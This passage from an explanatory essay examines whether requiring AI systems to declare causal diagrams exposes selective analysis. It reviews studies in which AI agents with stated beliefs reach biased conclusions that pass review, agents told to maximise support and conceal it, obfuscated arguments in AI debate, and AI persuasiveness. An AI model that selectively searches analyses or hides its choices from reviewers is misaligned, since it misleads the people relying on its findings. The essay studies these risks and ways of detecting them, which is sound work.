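Non-smokers have a 1% risk of lung cancer whether or not they drink coffee. If the analysis adjusts for smoking as "yes or no", the risk ratio for coffee is 1.71. If it separates heavy from light smokers, the ratio is 1. An AI could therefore name smoking as a confounder, adjust for it as its diagram requires, and still report that coffee raises the risk of lung cancer by 71%.

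### Agents that had only a belief

Miao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that AI systems can reach a preferred conclusion through choices that reviewers accept. Each of their agents analysed existing data on one of four topics: immigration and attitudes to the welfare state, coffee and health, teenagers' social media use and mental health, or body mass index and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria.

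Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration laws should be much tougher. The instructions also asked for a rigorous analysis, but not for any particular result. In each of ten rounds, each agent fitted ten statistical models with all its earlier results in view. It then chose one of its 100 models to report. Each question had 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs, which made 160 reports across all the questions.

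The agents tended to report results that matched their beliefs. On immigration, they estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Pro-immigration agents' estimates were on average 2.0 percentage points higher than those of anti-immigration agents. This gap was 72% as large as the 2.8-point gap between the two sides among 42 human teams that had used the same surveys. Agents that favoured coffee reported better health effects than agents that opposed it. On social media and gut bacteria, believers reported larger effects than sceptics.

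The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points. Because there was no real effect left to find, the agents must have produced the remaining gap through their choices.

Most of the analyses passed review. An AI agent first checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where needed. A reviewer built on a different company's model then passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and only these went into the comparisons above. The researchers also showed 40 of the analyses to people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields, who did not know an AI had produced them. Three people judged each analysis, and a majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly.

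The reviewers had to decide whether "a competent applied researcher could defend this analysis", and their instructions said that a different defensible choice was not a mistake. Two analyses with opposite conclusions can therefore both deserve to pass, so a pass did not mean that an analysis was correct. This standard is fair for a journal referee, but it gives a lay reviewer little help in deciding which conclusion to believe.

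### How exploration and selection add bias

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as they explored different kinds of analysis. Miao and colleagues quote the notes of two agents that had found almost the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were confounding the result and decided to look at changes within each country instead.

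Accepting a result and looking for confounders are each reasonable on their own, but an agent introduces bias if it looks for confounders only when it dislikes the result. A reviewer who sees only the final report cannot detect this, because the adjustment and the reason given for it are both sensible.

Selection, the choice of which analysis to report, adds further bias. Even if two agents had run the same 100 analyses, one could report an estimate from the top of the range and the other an estimate from the bottom. On all four questions, the reported estimates matched the agents' beliefs more closely than the average analysis from the tenth round did. Exploration and selection each contributed substantially to the bias.

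The agents, some of which had no stated belief, tried more than 6,000 analyses of the immigration data, and 4,392 passed quality checks and review. About 71% of these gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. Agents could measure "immigration" as the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (net arrivals). Other choices being equal, analyses of stocks leaned heavily towards negative conclusions and analyses of flows towards positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent would use flows were about twice those for an anti-immigration agent. Both measures fit the headline "immigration affects support for welfare", so this is a real case of an error, or at least a bias, that could hide in the estimand.

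A similar gap remained when every agent had to estimate the same estimand, the effect of immigrant stocks on a single combined score for welfare support. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so anyone who wants a particular answer can afford to run many analyses in search of it.

### Agents told to find support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) examined how much instructions can change the results. They ran 4,946 analyses using four language models, three datasets and five sets of instructions, with the estimand fixed in advance. The hypotheses were that soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news have policy views that better fit their declared ideology.

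An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, and passed 3,303 of them (67%). Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most determined agents. The determined agents were told to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to disclose this in the report.

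The auditor rejected 57% of these agents' runs, compared with 21% to 23% of the runs by agents that had neutral instructions or only a belief. Reading the whole record therefore exposed much of the searching, but 43% of their runs still passed, and auditing reduced the difference in conclusions without removing it.

Belief alone made only a modest difference here, but it divided the agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. One likely reason is that those agents had to fit 100 models and pick one, and their instructions reminded them of their perspective in every round. Bertran and colleagues did not require such a search. If that explains the difference, the main danger is an arguer that runs many analyses and declares one, and a reviewer needs to know how many it ran. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for this, the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among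 the analyses that could have been run.

The largest shift, 66 points, came from the data on programmers. These data are from a trial that randomised when the programmers could use AI, so there was no confounder to draw. The agents differed over choices such as how to handle zero values and how to structure the statistical model, which a causal diagram would not have exposed.

### Human teams with the same data

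Human researchers also disagree when they analyse the same data. Bertran and colleagues recount that in 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the question about soccer referees. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies.

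*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) re-examines 71 of these teams, whose 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers had stated their views on immigration law before analysing any data. Teams that wanted looser laws tended to report more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams that wanted tougher laws tended to report more negative ones. Combinations of five design decisions, including the choice between stocks and flows, accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

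The human benchmark behind the 72% figure comes from this study, whose result other researchers dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the pattern. When they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that their conclusions stand. Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, so a few teams could easily change the result. The dispute casts doubt on the comparison with humans but does not affect the gap between the AI agents.

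The human study also gives some reason to think that reviewers can detect biased choices. Other participants scored each team's design from a written description, without knowing whose it was or what results it had produced. On a standardised scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. Borjas and Breznau caution that the reviewers may simply have preferred conventional designs, which are not necessarily closer to the truth. Even so, scoring designs on a scale may show differences that a pass-or-fail check would miss.

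### Would a diagram have exposed these choices?

In the study by Miao and colleagues, none of the AI agents had to submit a causal diagram. Reviewers saw the outcome, the supposed cause, the sample, the control variables and the statistical model, which is about what a published paper would show. They did not see which variables the agent considered confounders, or why. The pass rates therefore show how easily selective analyses get through ordinary review, but not how easily they would get through if each came with a declared causal diagram.

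The best evidence that a declaration would help comes from a reanalysis of the soccer data. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argue that the teams disagreed mainly because the question was unclear and each team interpreted it differently. When they used a clear question, a precise estimand and causal reasoning based on theory, the results varied only within a narrow range. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, similarly argues that the teams in the immigration study were testing several hypotheses rather than one. That study had at least two measures of immigration and six of support for policy.

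The AI experiments fixed the estimand and still found disagreement, but they did not require causal reasoning. That leaves room for a diagram to make a difference. The two agents that reacted differently to the same negative association, for example, disagreed about whether something like this was going on:

Immigration ← National history → Support for welfare

An agent that ignored differences between countries would have had to leave national history out of its diagram. A reviewer could then have asked why that history would not affect both immigration and the welfare state.

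The dispute over the human teams shows both what a diagram can do and where it stops. The original study concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau reply that the analysis behind this conclusion adjusted for the teams' design choices, which are how ideology would affect the results:

Ideology → Design choices → Estimate

Design choices are mediators in this diagram, so adjusting for them would hide the effect of ideology. Anyone who has learned what a mediator is can follow that criticism. But the later argument with Auspurg and Brüderl is about how to code and weight the data, which the diagram's arrows don't represent.

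Miao and colleagues found that the choices behind an analysis of immigration were enough to predict fairly accurately whether its estimate would be positive or negative. The most informative choices were the welfare outcome, the countries included, the measure of immigration, the control variables and the statistical method. A declaration would cover most of these, since the estimand specifies the outcome, the countries and the measure, and the diagram has to justify the control variables. But an agent could still make these choices after seeing the results and then draw a diagram to match its choices.

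The timing of an agent's declaration may therefore matter more than its content. Opposing agents got nearly the same results in the first round, before they had anything to react to. If they had committed to an estimand, a diagram and a method at that stage, much of the gap between their results might never have developed. But an agent that already knew which measures favoured its side could still have chosen them from the start.

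### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Researchers who study AI debate have found a related problem. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them. The debaters break the question into smaller claims until they reach a disputed claim that the judge can check directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a dishonest debater can defeat this method by breaking an easy question into very hard ones. The honest debater may know that the argument contains a false claim but be unable to find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and earlier experiments had found it.

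In arithmetic, for example, a quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who insists that it is prime can pick some large number X and make two claims: the number has no prime factor up to X, and it has none between X and itself. At least one claim must be false, but the opponent can't say which without learning something about the factors, and that could take vastly longer than the test.

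A large causal diagram can put a critic in a similar position. The diagram with 12 variables and 20 arrows described earlier has 46 missing arrows. If each of these had an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance of all 46 being correct would be 0.98⁴⁶, or about 39%. A critic who investigated any one of them would almost certainly find nothing wrong, even though at least one is probably a mistake. The critic also couldn't tell the diagram apart from an honest AI's diagram of the same size.

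A diagram at least gives critics a finite list of assumptions to check, and software can narrow that list to the missing arrows that matter for the adjustment set. Critics can go through those one by one, provided someone knows enough to judge them.

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, changes who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
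2. The estimator gives each of these a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. A prover gains nothing by hiding an error too well for anyone to find, because it still can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

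An argument is stable if slight changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't change its conclusion much. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, so the protocol also rejects some correct but unstable arguments.

Many causal claims from a single observational study are delicate in this sense. Reversing one arrow in the coffee diagram changes the risk ratio from 1 to 2.93, so even moderate doubt about that arrow casts serious doubt on the conclusion. The case that smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight is sturdier because several kinds of study support it, and it would still have support without any one of them. An AI under this rule should therefore present independent evidence rather than add more assumptions. But the theorem is about computing effort, and the judge still has to decide the last small claim correctly. If that claim is that dusty work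 does not affect how much coffee people drink, a lay judge may not know whether it is true.

### Does a diagram lend unearned authority?

An AI might also use a diagram to impress reviewers who don't check it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to take this risk seriously. In one experiment, AI systems and people tried to change British volunteers' minds about policy issues in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the issues, had been paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points relative to a conversation about something else, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Coaching against the AI did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive.

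The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups in the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

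A diagram with 12 variables contains a claim about each of 66 pairs, more than the AI made in an average conversation. If people treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, a large diagram could persuade them whether or not its arrows are right. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not test diagrams or tell their volunteers to look for mistakes. In the decision experiments described earlier, people were most confident when they chose to see no diagram, which suggests that diagrams don't always make people more confident.

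Whether a capable arguer can hide an error in its assumptions probably depends largely on whether the declaration replaces the AI's usual argument or accompanies it. A short declaration in a fixed format would take away the speed and volume that made the AI so persuasive, but one at the end of a long, fluent conversation would add to them. It would be safer to limit the declaration's length and have reviewers judge it before they see the argument.

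Delaying the decision might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A written declaration stays the same during that time, so people can examine it once the conversation has lost most of its influence.

### What declaring an assumption changes

A capable AI can still hide an error in its assumptions. The reply to this objection is that people can contest a declared assumption and hold the AI to it later, which is much harder to do with an unstated one.

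Suppose an AI claims that a solvent causes kidney disease and declares that there are no unmeasured confounders. A factory nurse later points out that the oldest workers do most of the cleaning with the solvent. The nurse can identify which declared assumption is wrong, and the AI has to correct its estimate or explain why age doesn't matter. Without a declaration, the AI could answer that it had allowed for age all along. An expert might be able to tell from the analysis that it hadn't, but most reviewers could not.

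Declarations also let reviewers compare an AI's assumptions across disputes. If the AI draws an arrow from smoking to coffee when defending coffee, but from coffee to smoking when arguing against it, and no difference in timing explains the change, anyone with both diagrams can see the contradiction without knowing which arrow is right. Such contradictions may be common, since Miao and colleagues found that the same language model produced opposite conclusions depending only on the belief in its instructions.

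This works only if someone keeps the declarations and looks at them again. It also comes too late for irreversible decisions, such as operating on a patient.

A diagram doesn't show every choice that could hide an error, so the AI should also declare how the researchers measured each variable, what categories they used, and how many analyses it ran before choosing one. If the researchers recorded smoking only as "yes or no", the AI would have to state that next to its claim that smoking has been accounted for. An AI that ran 100 analyses could conceal this only by stating a false number, which a log of its work could disprove.

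## Does testing a claim under rival diagrams expose selective assumptions?

If an AI has hidden an error in an assumption, changing that assumption may change its conclusion. The main defence of requiring causal diagrams builds on this. The AI would have to show that its claim holds under every rival diagram, meaning every other diagram that informed people could defend for the same question. If the claim holds under only some of them, the AI would have to name the arrow it depends on.

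### The coffee claim under two diagrams

Suppose one AI draws an arrow from coffee to smoking and another draws it from smoking to coffee. From the same data, the first calculates a risk ratio of 2.93 for coffee's effect on lung cancer, and the second calculates 1. The data fit both diagrams equally well, and each AI adjusts for the right variables given its diagram. If each also had to analyse the other's diagram, both would report the same two ratios. They would then agree that coffee raises the risk of lung cancer in this population if it leads people to smoke, and that the data give no other reason to think coffee causes cancer. Their remaining disagreement would be about which habit leads to the other.

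The AI should report the two ratios separately. Their average is about 2, which is wrong under both diagrams.

Many studies of exercise record obesity only once, at the start, so it is unclear whether obesity kept people from exercising or a lack of exercise made them obese. Epidemiologists call this the confounder-mediator dilemma (Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues, 2025, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*). One common recommendation is to report the results both with and without adjustment for obesity.

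Bulbulia recommends that whenever experts disagree about the causal structure, researchers should draw several diagrams and run a separate analysis for each. The conclusion may be the same under all of them. If it differs, the researchers at least know what data to collect next. In the coffee example, they would need the dates when people took up each habit.

### Two experts and one drought

In *From open science to credible science*, Dee, Kimmel and colleagues tried this on a field experiment in New Mexico. For more than seven years, shelters kept two-thirds of the growing-season rain off plots of dry grassland. The researchers wanted to know how much of the damage to plant growth came from drier soil. Two of them, both experts on the subject, each drew a diagram. One diagram required adjusting for the soil and vegetation before the drought, and the other for yearly rainfall, temperature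 and the initial plant cover. The team ran the analysis with each set of adjustments and changed nothing else.

Drought reduced plant growth by about 88 units under both diagrams. This agreement is unsurprising because the experimenters assigned the shelters at random. Soil moisture was not randomised, so its estimated share of the effect depended much more on the diagram. It was −1.7 units under one diagram and +0.8 under the other. Both estimates were compatible with zero, so the experts' disagreement did not change the conclusion.

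Their agreement is still weak evidence that soil moisture doesn't matter. The study was too small to measure soil moisture's share precisely. Both analyses could also be wrong for the same reason, because neither had data on soil microbes. Microbes might help soil hold water while slowing plant growth, which would hide a real effect of moisture. Dee and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured variable about as influential as the initial plant cover could double the estimated effect of soil moisture.

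Dee and colleagues recommend publishing alternative diagrams before anyone knows the results. An AI that draws them afterwards can choose ones that support its claim.

### Why nobody can list every diagram

Three variables can form 25 diagrams without loops, five can form 29,281, and twelve can form about 5 × 10²⁶. Most of these are absurd because they include arrows such as one from lung cancer to a smoking habit that began decades earlier. But even if only ten pairs of variables are in doubt, and each could have an arrow in either direction or none, up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 diagrams remain.

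Many diagrams lead to the same analysis. A diagram with twelve variables has ten besides the cause and the outcome, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible adjustment sets. A computer could run the analysis with each set and group the diagrams by the resulting estimates, but this would leave out any variable that nobody has thought of.

Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, compute a range of answers for a whole set of diagrams without listing them:

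1. The user sorts the possible arrows into sure, forbidden and uncertain.
2. The program picks a diagram that fits these limits, finds an adjustment set for it and estimates the effect.
3. It changes the uncertain arrows step by step in whatever way lowers the estimate, while avoiding loops, until it can get no lower.
4. It repeats the search for the highest estimate and reports both extremes.

Their small example has four variables and two pairs in doubt. One pair may have an arrow or none, and the other may have an arrow in either direction or none. One of the six combinations contains a loop, which leaves five diagrams. The same variable is a confounder in two of these, a mediator in one and neither in the other two. From the coffee data, a user who was sure only that smoking causes cancer and that cancer causes neither smoking nor coffee drinking would get a range from 1 to 2.93.

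In 5,670 simulations, the range contained the true effect 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the version of the method. The ranges were on average more than twice as wide as they needed to be, partly because Padh and colleagues allowed for sampling error. As variables were added, checking every diagram quickly became impractical, while the search time stayed almost the same.

Padh and colleagues also used data from a trial of specialist home visits to babies with low birth weight. Earlier researchers had removed some of the children so that the groups were no longer comparable, and had simulated the test scores so that the true effect was known. Padh and colleagues ran a program that infers arrows from data, with the variables in ten different orders. They treated an arrow as certain if it appeared every time and as forbidden if it never appeared. The resulting range for the effect was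 2.4 to 7.2, which included the true effect of 4.7. But the lower limit typically shifted by about 2 when they resampled the data, so the range is weaker evidence that the visits helped than it appears.

The method has two limits that matter for checking an AI's claim. It assumes there are no unmeasured confounders, and the search may miss the most extreme diagram, which would make a claim look more robust than it is.

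### Adding arrows and deleting them

Padh and colleagues note that treating a known arrow as uncertain may widen the range of estimates but keeps it valid. Forbidding an arrow that really exists can leave the true value outside the range. If an AI forbids the arrow from smoking to coffee, every remaining diagram gives an estimate of 2.93, so the range shrinks to a single wrong number. A very narrow range is therefore a reason to check which arrows the AI has ruled out.

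Similarly, if an adjustment set is valid for a single diagram with surplus arrows, it is still valid without those arrows, as long as the rest of the diagram is right. This is why the usual advice is to draw an arrow when in doubt. Surplus arrows usually make the estimate less precise, though, and one from an unmeasured variable may make an estimate impossible. The advice also does not protect against drawing a real arrow backwards, which is the mistake at issue in the coffee dispute.

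### How much the data say without a diagram

It is possible to calculate a range with no diagram at all. Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, starts from what statisticians call the natural bounds:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

In the coffee table, 82 of the 2,000 people, or 4.1%, drank coffee and got lung cancer. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 abstainers would have got cancer if they had drunk coffee. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the risk if everyone drank coffee is between 4.1% and 54.1%. By the same reasoning, the risk if nobody did is between 1.4% and 51.4%. Coffee could therefore either prevent or cause a great deal of cancer.

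Bellot narrows such ranges by using the independences in the data. The resulting range holds for every diagram that implies those independences, including diagrams with hidden common causes. It relies on faithfulness, the assumption that no effects happen to cancel out. Bellot proves that this range is never wider than the natural bounds. Analysing every equivalent diagram separately may be impractical. Many are redundant, but Bellot conjectures that the number that still need checking grows with the number of variables.

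The table on coffee and cancer shows how much an independence in the data can narrow the range of possible effects. Coffee and cancer are unrelated among people with the same smoking status, so suppose coffee can affect cancer only by changing who smokes. Suppose also that something hidden, such as stress, leads people both to drink coffee and to smoke. The natural bounds then put the share of smokers at 40% to 90% if everyone drank coffee, and 10% to 60% if nobody did. With a 10% cancer risk for smokers and 1% for everyone else, the risk ratio for coffee is between 0.7 and 4.8. With no diagram, the range is far wider, from 0.08 to 39. Assuming that the two habits have no hidden common cause narrows it to between 1 and 2.93.

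A wide range of possible effects may come from a small sample or from the structure of the problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes for a given diagram with hidden confounders. They calculate the range for every version of the full population that is compatible with the sample, then find the part that all these ranges share. More data of the same kind are unlikely to remove the shared part. If it includes both harm and benefit, researchers need to measure something new or run an experiment.

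### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

If a rival diagram contains an unmeasured variable, analysts can't adjust for it, but they can work out how strong it would have to be to explain the result. This kind of analysis began with *Smoking and lung cancer* (Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, 1959, reprinted 2009), a reply to critics of the link between the two.

Suppose coffee has no effect on cancer, and a hidden trait accounts for the whole association. Let p₁ be the share of coffee drinkers who have the trait, p₀ the share of abstainers who have it, and R the number of times by which it multiplies the risk of cancer. The observed risk ratio is then:

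RR = [1 + p₁(R − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

The top of this fraction cannot exceed R, and the bottom cannot be less than 1, so R must be at least RR. The fraction also cannot exceed p₁/p₀, because multiplying out that inequality reduces it to p₀ ≤ p₁. For coffee, the trait must therefore multiply the risk by at least 2.93 and be at least 2.93 times as common among drinkers as among abstainers. These two conditions are Cornfield's inequalities.

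Fisher's theory of an inherited constitution has to explain why the heaviest-smoking doctors died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers. To account for this, the constitution would have to be at least 32 times as common among those doctors as among non-smokers. If even 4% of non-smokers had it, more than 100% of the heaviest smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) says this argument dealt Fisher's theory a "deathblow", whereas Vandenbroucke and colleagues credit the rise in lung cancer over time.

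Cornfield's inequalities treat the two strengths separately. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine them. Let k stand for p₁/p₀. For given values of k and R, the hidden trait produces the largest ratio when every coffee drinker has it, so that p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/k. Putting these values into the formula gives:

Largest possible RR = (k × R) ÷ (k + R − 1)

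Ding and VanderWeele prove that a version of this bound also holds for confounders with many levels and for several confounders taken together.

Smoking is a useful check because its strength is known. It is 4 times as common among coffee drinkers as among non-drinkers and multiplies the risk by 10, so it could produce a ratio of up to 40/13, or 3.08. That is more than the observed ratio of 2.93, so smoking is strong enough to explain the whole association. The observed ratio is slightly below the maximum because only 80% of the coffee drinkers smoke.

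The E-value reduces this to one number by supposing that the two strengths are equal. Setting k = R = E gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For coffee, this is 2.93 + √(2.93 × 1.93), or about 5.3. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) formally defines it as the smallest possible value of the larger of the two strengths. At least one strength must reach 5.3, but the other can be lower. Smoking could therefore explain the result even if it were only 4 times as common among coffee drinkers, as long as the other strength were at least 8.2.

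The E-value can also help when a variable is too coarse. In the earlier example with heavy and light smokers, adjusting for smoking as "yes or no" left a ratio of 1.83 among smokers, which has an E-value of 3.1. Heavy smoking tripled smokers' risk and was 6 times as common among those who drank coffee as among those who didn't, so it could produce a ratio of up to 2.25. An AI that said it had adjusted for smoking would have to explain why the amount people smoked was not enough to account for the remaining ratio of 1.83.

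### Criticisms of the E-value

An E-value is easy to calculate and to misuse. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) responds to a review by Blum and colleagues of 87 articles that reported E-values. Only 39% of the articles named a specific confounder that the researchers had not accounted for, and 38% gave an E-value for the main estimate but not for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For the coffee table, that end is a ratio of 1.92, and its E-value is 3.3, compared with 5.3 for the main estimate.

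Researchers also seem to report large E-values more often than small ones. VanderWeele and Mathur, who helped to develop the method, accept that this is likely and want journals to require some analysis of this kind in every observational study that aims to show causation. They also point out that in a comparison group of 69 papers without E-values, 75% did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

No fixed cut-off separates a reassuring E-value from a worrying one. Smoking is strong enough to explain the coffee result, even with an E-value as high as 5.3. VanderWeele and Mathur suggest comparing the E-value with the strength of known causes of the outcome. Inoue and colleagues give an example using 1,461 Americans, among whom those on low incomes were 1.27 times as likely to die during the study, which gave an E-value of 1.86. Using a related measure, the robustness value, they found that the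 result would withstand a confounder three times as strong as sex. An AI could make its claim look sturdy by picking a weak variable for this comparison, so somebody else should choose the variable.

If several important confounders are unmeasured, even a large E-value is little evidence of causation, because their combined effect may be very strong. VanderWeele and Mathur say that if three or four known confounders are missing, researchers probably have the wrong data for their question. The E-value also does not account for measurement error or biased selection of participants. Methods of this type work best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

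A more basic limitation of the E-value in the coffee dispute is that it measures whether a confounder could be strong enough to explain the association, but assumes that the variable is a confounder. Smoking has strengths of 4 and 10 whether it leads to coffee drinking or results from it, so a reviewer still has to settle the direction of the arrow.

### Sampling the analyses that nobody reported

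Rival diagrams change the arrows, but an AI can also be selective about how it measures variables, which people it includes and which statistical model it uses. A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis with every defensible combination of such choices and shows all the results. Dee and colleagues warn that some combinations may be arbitrary, and that results may differ because they estimate different quantities. Choosing which combinations to include also takes a lot of work.

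Miao and colleagues have AI agents do this work, in a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, a language model wrote descriptions of researchers who were for immigration, against it or neutral. Agents given these descriptions then logged every analysis they tried, not only the one they would report. Miao and colleagues compared each result reported by a human team with the 4,392 analyses that passed review.

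The comparison gives the m-value, short for "multiverse value":

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

A p-value measures how unusual the result would be across imaginary repetitions of the data collection, all analyzed the same way. An m-value instead varies the analysis of the data already collected.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams, comparing them with a collection of analyses by agents. If the teams' results had been typical of the collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, and 1.8% were below 0.01. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the teams' were in the most extreme 5% of the collection, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical confidence interval,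 so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error. The collection cost about $100 to produce.

Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but other explanations are possible. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and an unusual model can give an unusual result without any selection. The collection also mixes analyses of the stock of immigrants with analyses of the flow, and includes several measures of support for welfare, so some results may look extreme only because they answer a slightly different question.

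A low m-value also does not mean that an analysis is wrong. Suppose 100 agents analyse the coffee data and only two adjust for smoking. Those two report a ratio of 1, and the other 98 report 2.93. The correct answer then has an m-value of 2 × 2%, or 0.04, and looks suspicious, while the wrong answer looks normal. An m-value is a reason to ask why an AI chose its analysis. A good causal diagram can show why adjusting for smoking is right even if few agents did it.

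### Who should supply the rivals?

An AI that chooses its own rival diagrams can choose ones in which its claim holds. To defend the claim that coffee causes cancer, it could draw 20 diagrams that all have an arrow from coffee to smoking and differ only in arrows that don't affect which variables to adjust for, then report that the claim holds in all 20.

Reporting the full range of answers makes this kind of padding useless, because adding diagrams can never narrow a range. Averages, percentages and the m-value are easier to manipulate, since anyone who controls the collection can fill it with analyses that resemble the claim. Miao and colleagues stress that an m-value has meaning only relative to a stated collection. Even when it reports the full range, the AI can leave out a diagram that would change its answer, so somebody else has to supply at least some of the rival diagrams.

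An opponent has the strongest motive to find that diagram. An AI defending coffee would immediately draw the arrow from smoking to coffee. In the immigration experiment, agents with opposing beliefs favoured different measures, so together they covered more of the possible analyses than either side did alone.

But an opponent also has a motive to offer implausible rivals. Under Fisher's diagram, smoking does not cause lung cancer. If a claim had to hold under every diagram anyone proposed, one sceptic could have blocked the case against smoking for years. A rival should therefore count only if informed people could defend it. To show this, the opponent should give a source for the arrow that changes the answer, check the diagram against the data and, if the confounder is unmeasured, state how strong it would have to be. In Fisher's case, nobody had found a trait as strong as his theory required.

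Even with this test, the rule is harder on small effects than on large ones. At the Welsh nickel refinery, 16 workers died of lung cancer when about one death was expected. That ratio has an E-value of more than 31, so few rival diagrams could explain it. A real hazard that raises a risk by a fifth has an E-value of only 1.7, and in many subjects an opponent could plausibly propose a confounder that strong. Rejecting every such claim would leave real dangers unaddressed. Readers should therefore treat a claim that has a credible rival as conditional on a named arrow, not as disproved.

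A second AI could draw rival diagrams with little effort, and do so before it sees the declared one. But both systems may have the same blind spots. Seven of the twelve systems that Leban and colleagues tested made the same mistake about irrigation in every run. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with another company's model, the two versions agreed on 93% of the decisions about which human results were extreme. They take this as a sign that the m-value reflects the question and the data, but it could also mean that the two models have similar tendencies. Two systems trained on little text about a solvent could both draw diagrams that omit the fact that the oldest workers do most of the cleaning. Choosing a model from another developer and telling it to argue the opposite case would reduce this risk but not remove it.

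Outside experts are the best judges of whether an arrow is believable. Bulbulia recommends involving subject specialists because someone skilled at drawing diagrams can still fill them with implausible assumptions. People with direct experience can help too, as the workshop on online medical consultations showed. Experts are slow and expensive, though, and when an AI disputes their consensus, they may dismiss its diagram as one that no informed person could defend, which would settle the dispute by definition. They should have to say which arrow is wrong and give evidence, just as the AI does.

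The three sources work best together. An opponent and an independent AI can propose rivals, software can discard those that leave the answer unchanged, and experts can spend their time on the few arrows that remain. Neither Dee and colleagues nor Padh and colleagues tested their methods against someone trying to mislead, so it is unknown how well this would work against a capable arguer. All three sources could also overlook the same confounder, so the AI should report an E-value, or a similar measure for other kinds of outcome, even when every rival diagram supports its claim.

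## How would the requirement work in a real dispute?

Paracetamol, called acetaminophen in the United States and sold there as Tylenol, is the painkiller doctors usually recommend first during pregnancy. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began changing the drug's label to warn that use in pregnancy may be associated with autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The agency added that "a causal relationship has not been established". President Donald Trump went further and told pregnant women not to take the drug. Consultant360's *Federal Officials Plan Label Change on the Risk of Acetaminophen Use* reports that officials cited a review by researchers at Mount Sinai and Harvard. In that review, *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, Prada, Ritz and colleagues (2025) consider a causal link plausible.

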